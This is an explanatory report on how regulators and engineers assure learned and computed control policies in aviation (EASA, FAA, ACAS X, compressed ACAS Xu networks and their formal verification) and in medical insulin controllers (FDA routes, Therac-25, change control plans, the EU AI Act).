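Issue 3 extends learning assurance from training data to training scenarios. According to mefby, the developer must show that the data, scenarios or written knowledge behind a system are correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with situations it never met in training. Scenarios are presumably the counterpart of a data set for a policy that learned in a simulator, but they are harder to check. The developer of a network that finds runways can check the labels and count the errors because every image has a right answer, whereas a braking policy trained by trial and error has a reward and a simulator but no labels. If the simulated cars ahead rarely brake hard, as happened with an early network by Prebet and colleagues, the set of scenarios may look complete even though the policy has had little practice at this important case.

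Some of this work is outside aviation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision.

Nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, so EASA uses the operational design domain instead, which mefby reports it calls a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who cannot tell which rule produced an output can still check that the developer had declared the system able to handle the situation. This check is much weaker than traceability. Most of the crashes that Prebet and colleagues found behind a braking car happened in situations their network was supposed to handle, so an auditor could have confirmed that the car was within its domain without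 learning why it crashed.

Issue 3 also adds an incentive for systems that improve safety. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. According to mefby, EASA now proposes that a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, if a dedicated board approves. The reduction would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic. The proposal directly addresses the safety benefits lost by refusing learned policies, but it would also mean less evidence about the very systems expected to bring the largest benefits.

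### Case by case in the United States

The FAA began with individual applications and intends to generalise from them. It settles new questions through issue papers, documents in which the agency and an applicant agree on how a particular product will meet the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA prefers existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and wants to start with less critical functions. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers must remain accountable.

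The roadmap separates "learned" systems, which finish training before approval and stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting as they fly. The first approvals are for learned systems only. The distinction depends only on when training happens, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then frozen would count as learned.

Collins Aerospace took a small network through this process. Its function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, a job previously suited to an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because a bad recommendation does little harm while a pilot decides whether to follow it, and they classified it as level D. Collins supplied a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

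- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the tools and settings used in training
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how this evidence satisfies its rules. The issue paper applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, stress that the network had to meet all the usual requirements.

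That is true, but level D has few requirements to waive. It doesn't require anyone to review source code or measure structural coverage, so the FAA didn't have to decide what could replace them. The task also suited a network unusually well, because the slower algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins wanted. An engineer training a policy to handle emergencies rarely has such a reference. The case shows that a regulator will accept evidence about data and training for a network that advises, but it doesn't settle much about one that moves the controls.

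### A joint standard, still in draft

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is trying to agree on level C. Its standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, has not been published yet. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot when its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June 2026.

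According to the slides, the first issue covers only networks that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, up to level C. A developer cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately. Reinforcement learning has to wait for a second issue, and EUROCAE does not expect even the analysis of what is missing for it until June 2027. For now, a developer with a policy trained by reinforcement learning has only the non-binding text of Issue 3 to work from in Europe and must negotiate individually in the United States.

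The draft follows the W-shaped process and groups the network with the code that prepares its data into a "machine learning constituent", so that the rest of the aircraft can treat it as an ordinary component. Existing standards still apply to the software and hardware that run it, but checking that the installed network behaves like the trained one does not fit into them. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can only do this check after assembling the parts, because examining any single program or chip is not enough.

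The FAA's objection is that the draft puts too much weight on how people developed the network and too little on the network they ended up with. In meetings with industry it has named six properties of a finished model that it wants developers to set requirements for and measure:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
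- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in that estimate
- sensitivity, or how much the output moves when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across the permitted inputs

This criticism applies less to DO-178C, which the agency has accepted even though it is also largely a process standard. The process for hand-written code produces requirements, code and links between them, all of which an outsider can inspect. Training a network produces a set of weights, and the same process can lead to quite different behaviour, as it did with Liu's eight networks. The committee would dispute part of the criticism, since in its slides it calls the draft performance-based as well, and describes a deployed model as simply software that is either correct or not.

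The FAA's list also has gaps. Precision and expected error are averages, so they can hide rare failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report an unusual definition of "unintended" behaviour, which covers whatever the model does outside its operational design domain. In ordinary software, the term covers anything without a requirement behind it, such as a forgotten debugging switch that could come on during normal operation. Under the FAA's definition, the unsafe regions that Prebet and colleagues found inside their network's domain would be errors in its intended behaviour. Measuring the finished model would catch more of these errors if it included the kind of exhaustive search that found those regions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention formal methods among the techniques under consideration in Europe.

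### When the network is retrained

An approval under either system applies to one frozen network. Even when the weights stay the same, EASA requires the developer to analyse the impact of moving the network to a different computer or changing the development tools, and to work out which objectives to meet again. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

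Retraining is a larger change than either of those. When hand-written code changes, engineers trace the changed lines to the affected requirements and tests, repeat the work for those, and keep the rest of the evidence. A retrained network has no such links to show which behaviours changed. The cautious course is to treat it as a new network and replace all the evidence about the old one, including the performance tests, the generalisation estimate and the comparison between the trained and installed versions. The hazard assessment, the requirements and the description of the domain don't depend on the weights, so they can usually stay.

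Under the US rules for equipment of the kind Collins makes, a manufacturer can make minor changes without asking the regulator first, but has to apply for approval again if a change requires a substantially complete new investigation. Retraining requires one for the network, though perhaps not for the equipment around it, so a retrained flight controller could need a new application when a small retrained adviser would not.

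The repeated tests need not be expensive, since most of them run on a computer without anyone reading code. New test data can cost more, because any test examples used in retraining no longer count as independent. For a camera-based system, replacing those examples may require more flights.

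## What happened when computed tables replaced written rules in aircraft collision avoidance?

Airliners carry a last-resort system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid an imminent collision with another aircraft. The version in general use follows written rules. Its standardised successor looks up its advice in a table that an algorithm computed, and researchers have compressed one version of that table into neural networks. The task has stayed nearly the same, so this history comes closest to a direct comparison of hand-written, computed and learned policies.

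### The written rules of TCAS II

The written rules are those of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which the US has required on larger airliners since the end of 1993. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic logic. The program extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting five seconds later to give the pilot time to react. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves enough separation.

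Most of the complexity in the TCAS rules is in the exceptions. Engineers added rules for noisy sensors, for several intruders at once, and for when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instructions to descend. Reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later modified the rules to handle that situation.

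Decades of such additions made the rules hard to understand. Version 7 alone contained more than 300 changes, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested on about two million simulated encounters (*Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I*, 1999). In 2010, the laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* described some of the rules as ones "whose justification has been lost". An expert told the Flight Safety Foundation that only a few people really understood the pseudocode, the semi-formal text that specifies the logic.

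TCAS worked well despite this. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots comply. But it alerted too often. About half of its US advisories involved aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions, which is normal and safe. These alerts were difficult to reduce because any change to the rules could affect the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict.

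### How an algorithm computes the advice

The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a computed policy. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and assigned a penalty to each outcome. They then used an algorithm called dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

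A small example with invented numbers and only two actions shows the calculation. Height is measured in blocks, and the intruder stays level. If the two aircraft are at the same height when they meet, they collide, and the penalty is 1,000 points. At each step the system either stays silent, which carries no penalty, or advises a climb, which carries a penalty of 10. If it stays silent, its own aircraft has a 60% chance of staying at the same height and a 20% chance each of drifting up or down one block. After a climb advisory, the aircraft has an 80% chance of rising one block and a 10% chance each of rising two blocks or none.

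One step before the meeting, at the intruder's height, the average penalty is 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 for staying silent and 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 for climbing, so the algorithm selects climbing and records 110 for that position. It does the same for the other heights, then moves back a step and uses the recorded penalties to evaluate the earlier choices. One block above the intruder with two steps left, the average penalty is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 28 for staying silent and 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 for climbing.

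| Height relative to intruder | One step left: silence | One step left: climb | Two steps left: silence | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks above | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 block above | 200 | 10 | 28 | 11 |
| Level | 600 | 110 | 108 | 29 |
| 1 block below | 200 | 810 | 142 | 119 |

An aircraft one block below the intruder would probably hit it by climbing with one step left, but with two steps left there is usually time to pass above it. The designer controls this behaviour by setting the penalties. If the penalty for an alert were 100 instead of 10, an aircraft one block above the intruder with two steps left would incur a lower penalty by staying silent (100) than by alerting (110), so the system would wait another step.

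The version of ACAS X for airliners describes an encounter by the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. It assigns the largest penalty to a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small penalties to advisories and reversals. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the problem might need as many as 10 million states, but that a desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

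Once a second in flight, the program estimates where the aircraft might be, averages the table's values over those possibilities and picks the action with the best average. It can also adjust the values with "online costs", for example to discourage descending near the ground. Some results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When an intruder is at nearly the same height, the best choice is sometimes to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, which TCAS does not do.

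### Safer and quieter, with one exception

Kochenderfer and colleagues assessed ACAS X on four sets of encounters. The first held radar recordings of over 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. The others were random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, simulations of particular procedures, and deliberately difficult cases. With TCAS, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 9.0% of what it would be with no system. With ACAS X it was 4.8%, a reduction of nearly half. The overall alert rate fell by 40%, but not every kind of alert became rarer:

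| Situation | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel runway approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its designers had not explicitly modelled them. These approaches bring aircraft close together but carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake.

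The comparison probably overstates ACAS X's advantage somewhat, because the team repeatedly tuned the logic on the same four sets. The radar recordings also omit encounters in which TCAS issued no alert, so they can't show whether ACAS X would have issued one. However, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports significant improvements in safety and alert rates on several sets of simulated encounters. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from giving up written rules. TCAS dates from a time when computers could not have handled such a table, and engineers writing new rules with the same airspace data might have closed part of the gap.

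### What the auditors examined

Nobody could read the new logic as rules, so reviewers examined what had produced it and how it behaved. The statistical model used for testing was based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, and reviewers could ask whether it still resembled real traffic. The developers spent 15 months tuning the penalties used to compute the logic, alternating between simulation and adjustment. They had to find a balance between safety and disruption that regulators, manufacturers and pilots would accept.

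The table became part of the standard. Manufacturers had to translate the TCAS pseudocode into their own programs, but for ACAS X they all get the same numbers and a reference program, as *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes. The program that reads the table is still ordinary software, so DO-178C can apply to it as usual. But checking that program reveals little about the advice, which depends on the numbers in the table.

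Engineers therefore relied heavily on simulation. Random encounters rarely produce near mid-air collisions, so engineers can generate dangerous encounters more often and correct for this when they calculate the risk. Katz and colleagues also report 279 scripted encounters in real aircraft and a nine-month trial across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

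### A formal check of 649 billion situations

While ACAS X was still in development, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared its table with a mathematical standard of safety in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked out the intruder positions for which a given advisory prevents a near mid-air collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the equipped aircraft doesn't turn, and that its pilot complies within a set delay. Checking each situation then takes only simple arithmetic, so they could check all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

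With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points were either safe or impossible for any advisory to make safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been safer. In one case, two aircraft were about to cross safely in altitude, one climbing and the other descending. ACAS X advised "do not climb", which levelled the climbing aircraft off in the intruder's path, and a near mid-air collision followed about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began working to improve the estimate.

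The 2.3% is not a failure rate, because it gives rare and common situations equal weight and assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, although ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. The check could also have missed failures, because it ignored online costs and covered only the grid points. Between those points the program interpolates, and it can choose an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. Jeannin and colleagues suggested several ways of building their safe regions into ACAS X, including checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if necessary.

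### Compressing the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and its table for these is much larger. Even after the developers thinned it by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics can store perhaps 120 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space. In this kind of policy compression, the table gives a correct answer for every grid point.

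The network's advisory differed from the table's at 2% of the points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network was safer, with 12.7 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters compared with 15.5 for the table. Julian and colleagues think this is because the network's output varies smoothly between grid points. But the network was 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The first set had 25% more near mid-air collisions than an updated table. After two changes to the training, the networks matched the table on safety but reversed their advice slightly more often.

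One of those changes was to retrain the networks with the online costs taken into account. Engineers had been using these costs to fine-tune the table, but the same costs had much less effect on the networks, which left engineers with less control over the system. Training had rewarded a wide gap between the best advisory and the rest, so a small cost no longer changed their order.

The compressed networks became a standard test for proof tools. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early tool that treats a network as a system of equations. The tool proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations.

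Another result showed how hard it is to write requirements after the fact. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. Reluplex timed out on some of the other questions, though tools in the 2026 competition settled every question about networks of this kind.

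### Safe advice at one moment and safety in flight

Each of these properties concerns one output for one set of inputs. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs, because each turn changes the inputs the network receives a second later. A left turn and the right turn that follows it might each satisfy every property but together keep the aircraft on a collision course. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the network and the motion of the aircraft together.

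Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight. They rounded the inputs to a grid and worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, looking for a path that began outside the system's range. They usually found one in less than a minute and confirmed it by running the original networks without the rounding.

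In one case, the drone was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near miss. The intruder's bearing had just passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. A batch of 1.5 million runs produced about 17 near mid-air collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but it took about 14 such batches to produce one when the altitude difference was changing.

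The result applies to an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table, so some of the failures, especially those in which a slow drone meets a fast intruder, may come from the original design rather than the compression. Closed-loop proofs are possible in narrower conditions. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for networks inspired by ACAS X that hold as long as the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds.

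### Which audit questions got easier?

Coverage improved most when a table replaced the rules. Jeannin and colleagues could compare every grid point with a proved standard, whereas running every path through the lookup program would prove almost nothing. That result doesn't apply to the networks, because they disagree with the table at some points. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid called a Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Checks of the table would then still be valid at the grid points, but any faults in the table would remain too.

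In one respect, behaviour also became easier to explain. Some TCAS rules had lost their justification, whereas the extra alerts on parallel approaches had a clear cause in the model. But the model's penalties were set by tuning, so few individual table entries trace to a specific requirement. When a network departs from the table, the reason lies somewhere in its training.

The computed tables are in principle harder to read than the written rules, but outsiders lost less than this suggests, because so few people understood the TCAS pseudocode. The model and the list of penalties used to compute a table are also easier to discuss than thousands of interacting exceptions. A neural network that approximates the table adds a layer that nobody can read, even if the table is available for comparison.

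Changes are easier to install in a table than in written rules, because the manufacturer uploads new numbers and leaves the code alone. Their effects are no easier to control, since a new cost can alter entries anywhere in the table and engineers have to repeat the simulations. TCAS had much the same problem. The networks made it worse, because even fine-tuning with online costs came to require retraining.

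TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, which helps investigators reconstruct an incident. With TCAS, investigators can identify the rule that applied. With the ACAS X table, they can look up the score for each alternative and recalculate it from the model. A network that compresses the table also gives a score for each alternative, but investigators would need the original table to tell whether that score reflects the designers' model or a compression error.

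## How do medical device regulators assess algorithms that control treatment?

Medical regulators can often directly measure the outcome they care about, whereas engineers judged TCAS and ACAS X largely in simulation because mid-air collisions are too rare to provide enough data. Automated insulin delivery for diabetes is the clearest example. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

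*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes the two main types of algorithm. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is a hand-written formula that sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Model-predictive control (MPC) is a computed policy that uses equations for the patient's metabolism to predict the effects of different dosing plans, gives the first dose of the best one, and recalculates a few minutes later. MPC can allow for delays in the sensor's readings and the insulin's effect, whereas PID reacts only after glucose has moved.

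### Routes to the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. For a class III device, the manufacturer needs premarket approval (PMA) and has to show that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), where the manufacturer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already on sale. A new type of device has no predicate, so US law automatically puts it in class III, however low its risk. The manufacturer can then request a De Novo classification into a lower class. If the device goes into class II, the FDA writes "special controls", rules specific to that type of device.

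The FDA first authorized insulin controllers of this kind through its De Novo route. Tandem Diabetes Care applied in July 2019 for Control-IQ, which grew out of research at the University of Virginia, and the FDA created a class II category for it that December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the rules. Other manufacturers can now use Control-IQ as a predicate. According to Innolitics, one that did so also ran a clinical non-inferiority study, which aims to show that results are not worse by more than a set margin. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which runs on the pump, under the same regulation (FDA, 2025).

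Whether a policy is learned could still matter at this stage. If a new device works differently from its predicate, the FDA has to decide whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions. If it does, the device can't use the 510(k) route. A manufacturer that replaced a formula with a neural network would have to argue that the change raises no such questions. That would probably be easier for a network that imitates a cleared algorithm than for one that learned a new dosing policy.

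### What the special controls require

The special controls don't prescribe how a controller should calculate doses. They require the manufacturer to supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and the situations they will face, and to cover each type of insulin or justify leaving one out. The manufacturer must also run a study showing that users can operate the device safely. The label must warn against use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them.

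Many of the other requirements concern the connections between devices. The controller can normally connect only to sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose. It must keep treatment safe when a connection drops or a reading falls outside the specified bounds. Manufacturers can also cap the dose, which is a simple form of shield.

The FDA also requires traceability, but in a form that a learned policy can satisfy. The manufacturer traces each hazard to a measure that controls it, rather than linking requirements to code, and shows that the measure works in the finished device. For example, a dose cap or an alarm might control the hazard of an overdose during sleep, and neither depends on how the algorithm chose the dose.

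The logging rule is less suited to learned policies. It requires the controller to store its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so an investigator can tell whether the pump delivered what the controller commanded. But it doesn't require glucose readings or the algorithm's version, which an investigator would need to replay a network's decision. These requirements are only a minimum, and a sensible manufacturer would store more.

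### Therac-25 and the software standard

A clinical trial is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in thousands of treatments. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had a hand-written control program. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died from them.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger than its electron treatment beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program missed changes made during that time. That part kept the beam at X-ray strength, while another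 part turned the target out of the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Three weeks later, the same fault gave another patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte number was not zero. It added one to this number on every pass instead of setting it to one. A byte holds values only up to 255, so the number returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the button when the number was zero.

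A careful reviewer could have found the Yakima fault, which is visible in one line of code. The Tyler fault was harder to find because it depended on two parts of the program running at once and on how fast the operator typed. Measuring code coverage would not have revealed it, since ordinary treatments ran the same code without failing.

An auditor would have done better to ask what would happen if the software was wrong. The Therac-25 had the same editing fault as the older Therac-20, but the Therac-20 had separate circuits that blocked the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the program. The FDA still accepted the new machine as equivalent to earlier models. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, whose 1993 investigation is the standard account, found that AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong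 mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical software, dates from 2006 and sorts software into three classes by how badly its failure could hurt someone. Engineers have to assume that the software will fail, then judge the possible harm after accounting for any protection outside the software. Class A software can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could kill or seriously injure. Every class needs written requirements and tests against them. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each unit of code, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

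An insulin controller would normally be in class C unless something outside it limited the harm. The standard doesn't require a particular level of code coverage, so manufacturers avoid the problem that a single test can cover all of a neural network's code. The requirement for a detailed design of each unit is harder to apply to a network, because the design can describe the code that multiplies the weights but not why the weights produce a given dose.

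### Measuring the patient

The usual measure of an insulin controller is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A sensor that measures glucose every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so even a short trial gives plenty of data on each participant. The trial also tests the sensor, algorithm, pump and patient together. The FDA can therefore learn how well a controller works on average without reading its algorithm.

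Time in range can be used to compare very different algorithms. In *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a 2022 meta-analysis, MPC systems raised time in range by 12.6 percentage points over conventional insulin therapy, and PID systems raised it by 9.6. The 95% confidence interval for PID ran from −3.7 to 22.9, so the result doesn't show which is better.

Whether a policy is written or learned matters less for medical devices than in aviation, but trials are much better at measuring common outcomes than rare ones. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Artificial pancreas improves blood glucose in children* describes a 13-week trial with 102 children. Even if all of them had used the device and none had suffered a severe event, the 3/*n* rule would only have shown that the rate was below about one event per child every eight and a half years. The FDA can require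 manufacturers to keep collecting data after launch to look for rare harms. A reviewer can calculate the largest dose a written formula could ever command, but establishing that limit for a network takes a formal proof or a cap on the output.

### A network that imitates an insulin controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of their own MPC algorithm, then compared the two on patients in a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant uses both treatments in random order. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults with type 1 diabetes spent 20 hours in a hotel with each controller. They were 22 to 68 years old and already used automated insulin delivery. Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists the trial as open-label, so participants and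 staff could know which controller was running.

| Result | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Variation in glucose (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Computing load | About one sixth | Full |

When the two controllers received the same inputs, their recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour. No serious adverse events occurred. The lower computing load is useful because insulin pumps have little processing power.

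The trial shows that a network can copy this algorithm closely enough to give nearly the same results under supervision, but the trial was far too small to establish safety. Participants used the network for a total of 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Seeing no serious events in that time would only rule out a rate higher than about one every four days.

The trial also does not show that a network can learn to control diabetes by itself. As with the compressed ACAS Xu table, an existing policy supplied the right answer for every training example. An auditor can compare the network's doses with the original's for millions of simulated inputs, so the network is much easier to check than most learned policies. The University of Virginia team hopes that later networks will learn from each wearer's data. Such a network could differ from the original by design, and the trial provides little evidence about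 whether its doses would be safe.

A follow-up used a much smaller network, at 11 Kb compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that six adults used it in everyday life for a week and their usual commercial systems for another week. Average glucose fell from 168 to 161 mg/dL, which is encouraging but could easily be chance with six people. In a separate comparison on past data, 99% of the network's doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. If the system doses every five minutes, the other 1% is about three doses a day, and an auditor would want to know how large those differences can get. A larger home trial, with a target of 40 people, began in September 2025, according to PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study*.

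### Approving changes in advance

A trial result applies to the version of the algorithm that the patients used. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a dosing network probably could. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such planned changes when it reviews the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers AI-enabled devices on all three routes to market.

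In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, sets out how it will develop, test and install it, and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA Law Blog's *Small change* (2025) says the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of changes, specific enough to test, and that the manufacturer must state whether it will install them automatically or manually. According to Healthcare Dive, a change has to match the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission, and that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do.

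Suppose a manufacturer has clearance for a network that doses insulin for adults with type 1 diabetes. The plan permits the manufacturer only to retrain the same network on more patient records. The manufacturer sets aside some records for testing. Each new version must keep simulated patients' glucose in range for at least as long as the current version does, without increasing time below 70 mg/dL in any age group or changing the dose cap. The manufacturer releases a version that passes to 1% of users first and withdraws it if low glucose becomes more common.

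| Proposed change | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new records and pass every test | Install the new version and document it |
| Retrain, but with more low glucose in people over 65 | Keep the current version |
| Raise the dose cap | Make a new submission, because the plan doesn't include it |
| Offer the device to children | Make a new submission, because the intended use changes |
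| Let each device retrain on its wearer's data | Make a new submission, because the plan covers only central retraining |

The tests are the weakest part of this plan. Old records can't show how glucose would have responded to the new network's doses, because they only cover the doses that patients received. The manufacturer must therefore use simulated patients or run another trial. Since 2008, the FDA has accepted a simulator developed by the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials, but that doesn't make it a substitute for human trials. A simulator may also leave out problems such as illness or a leaking pump. If the network imitates an existing algorithm, comparing it with the original would provide much of the missing evidence.

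The August 2025 guidance still appears to be current. Separate guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025, and the FDA has made finalising it a priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Other countries may adopt change plans too. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to do so (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

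### Two sets of rules in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest class, whereas the US puts insulin controllers in class II. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews the technical and clinical evidence. The manufacturer needs this assessment whether the policy is hand-written or learned.

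The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules defined by people, so the Act covers a network that learned dosing from patient data but not a plain PID formula. However, the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines also exclude some learned models that merely approximate established optimisation methods, and a manufacturer might argue that the Virginia network is one of these.

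Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation and make the system log events automatically. The system must be accurate, robust and secure, and people must be able to oversee it, though it isn't obvious what oversight should mean for a pump that adjusts doses while its wearer is asleep. The data requirements resemble EASA's learning assurance and are more explicit than anything in the FDA's special controls. The Act also has its own version of a change plan, under which a system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified for the original one.

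These high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

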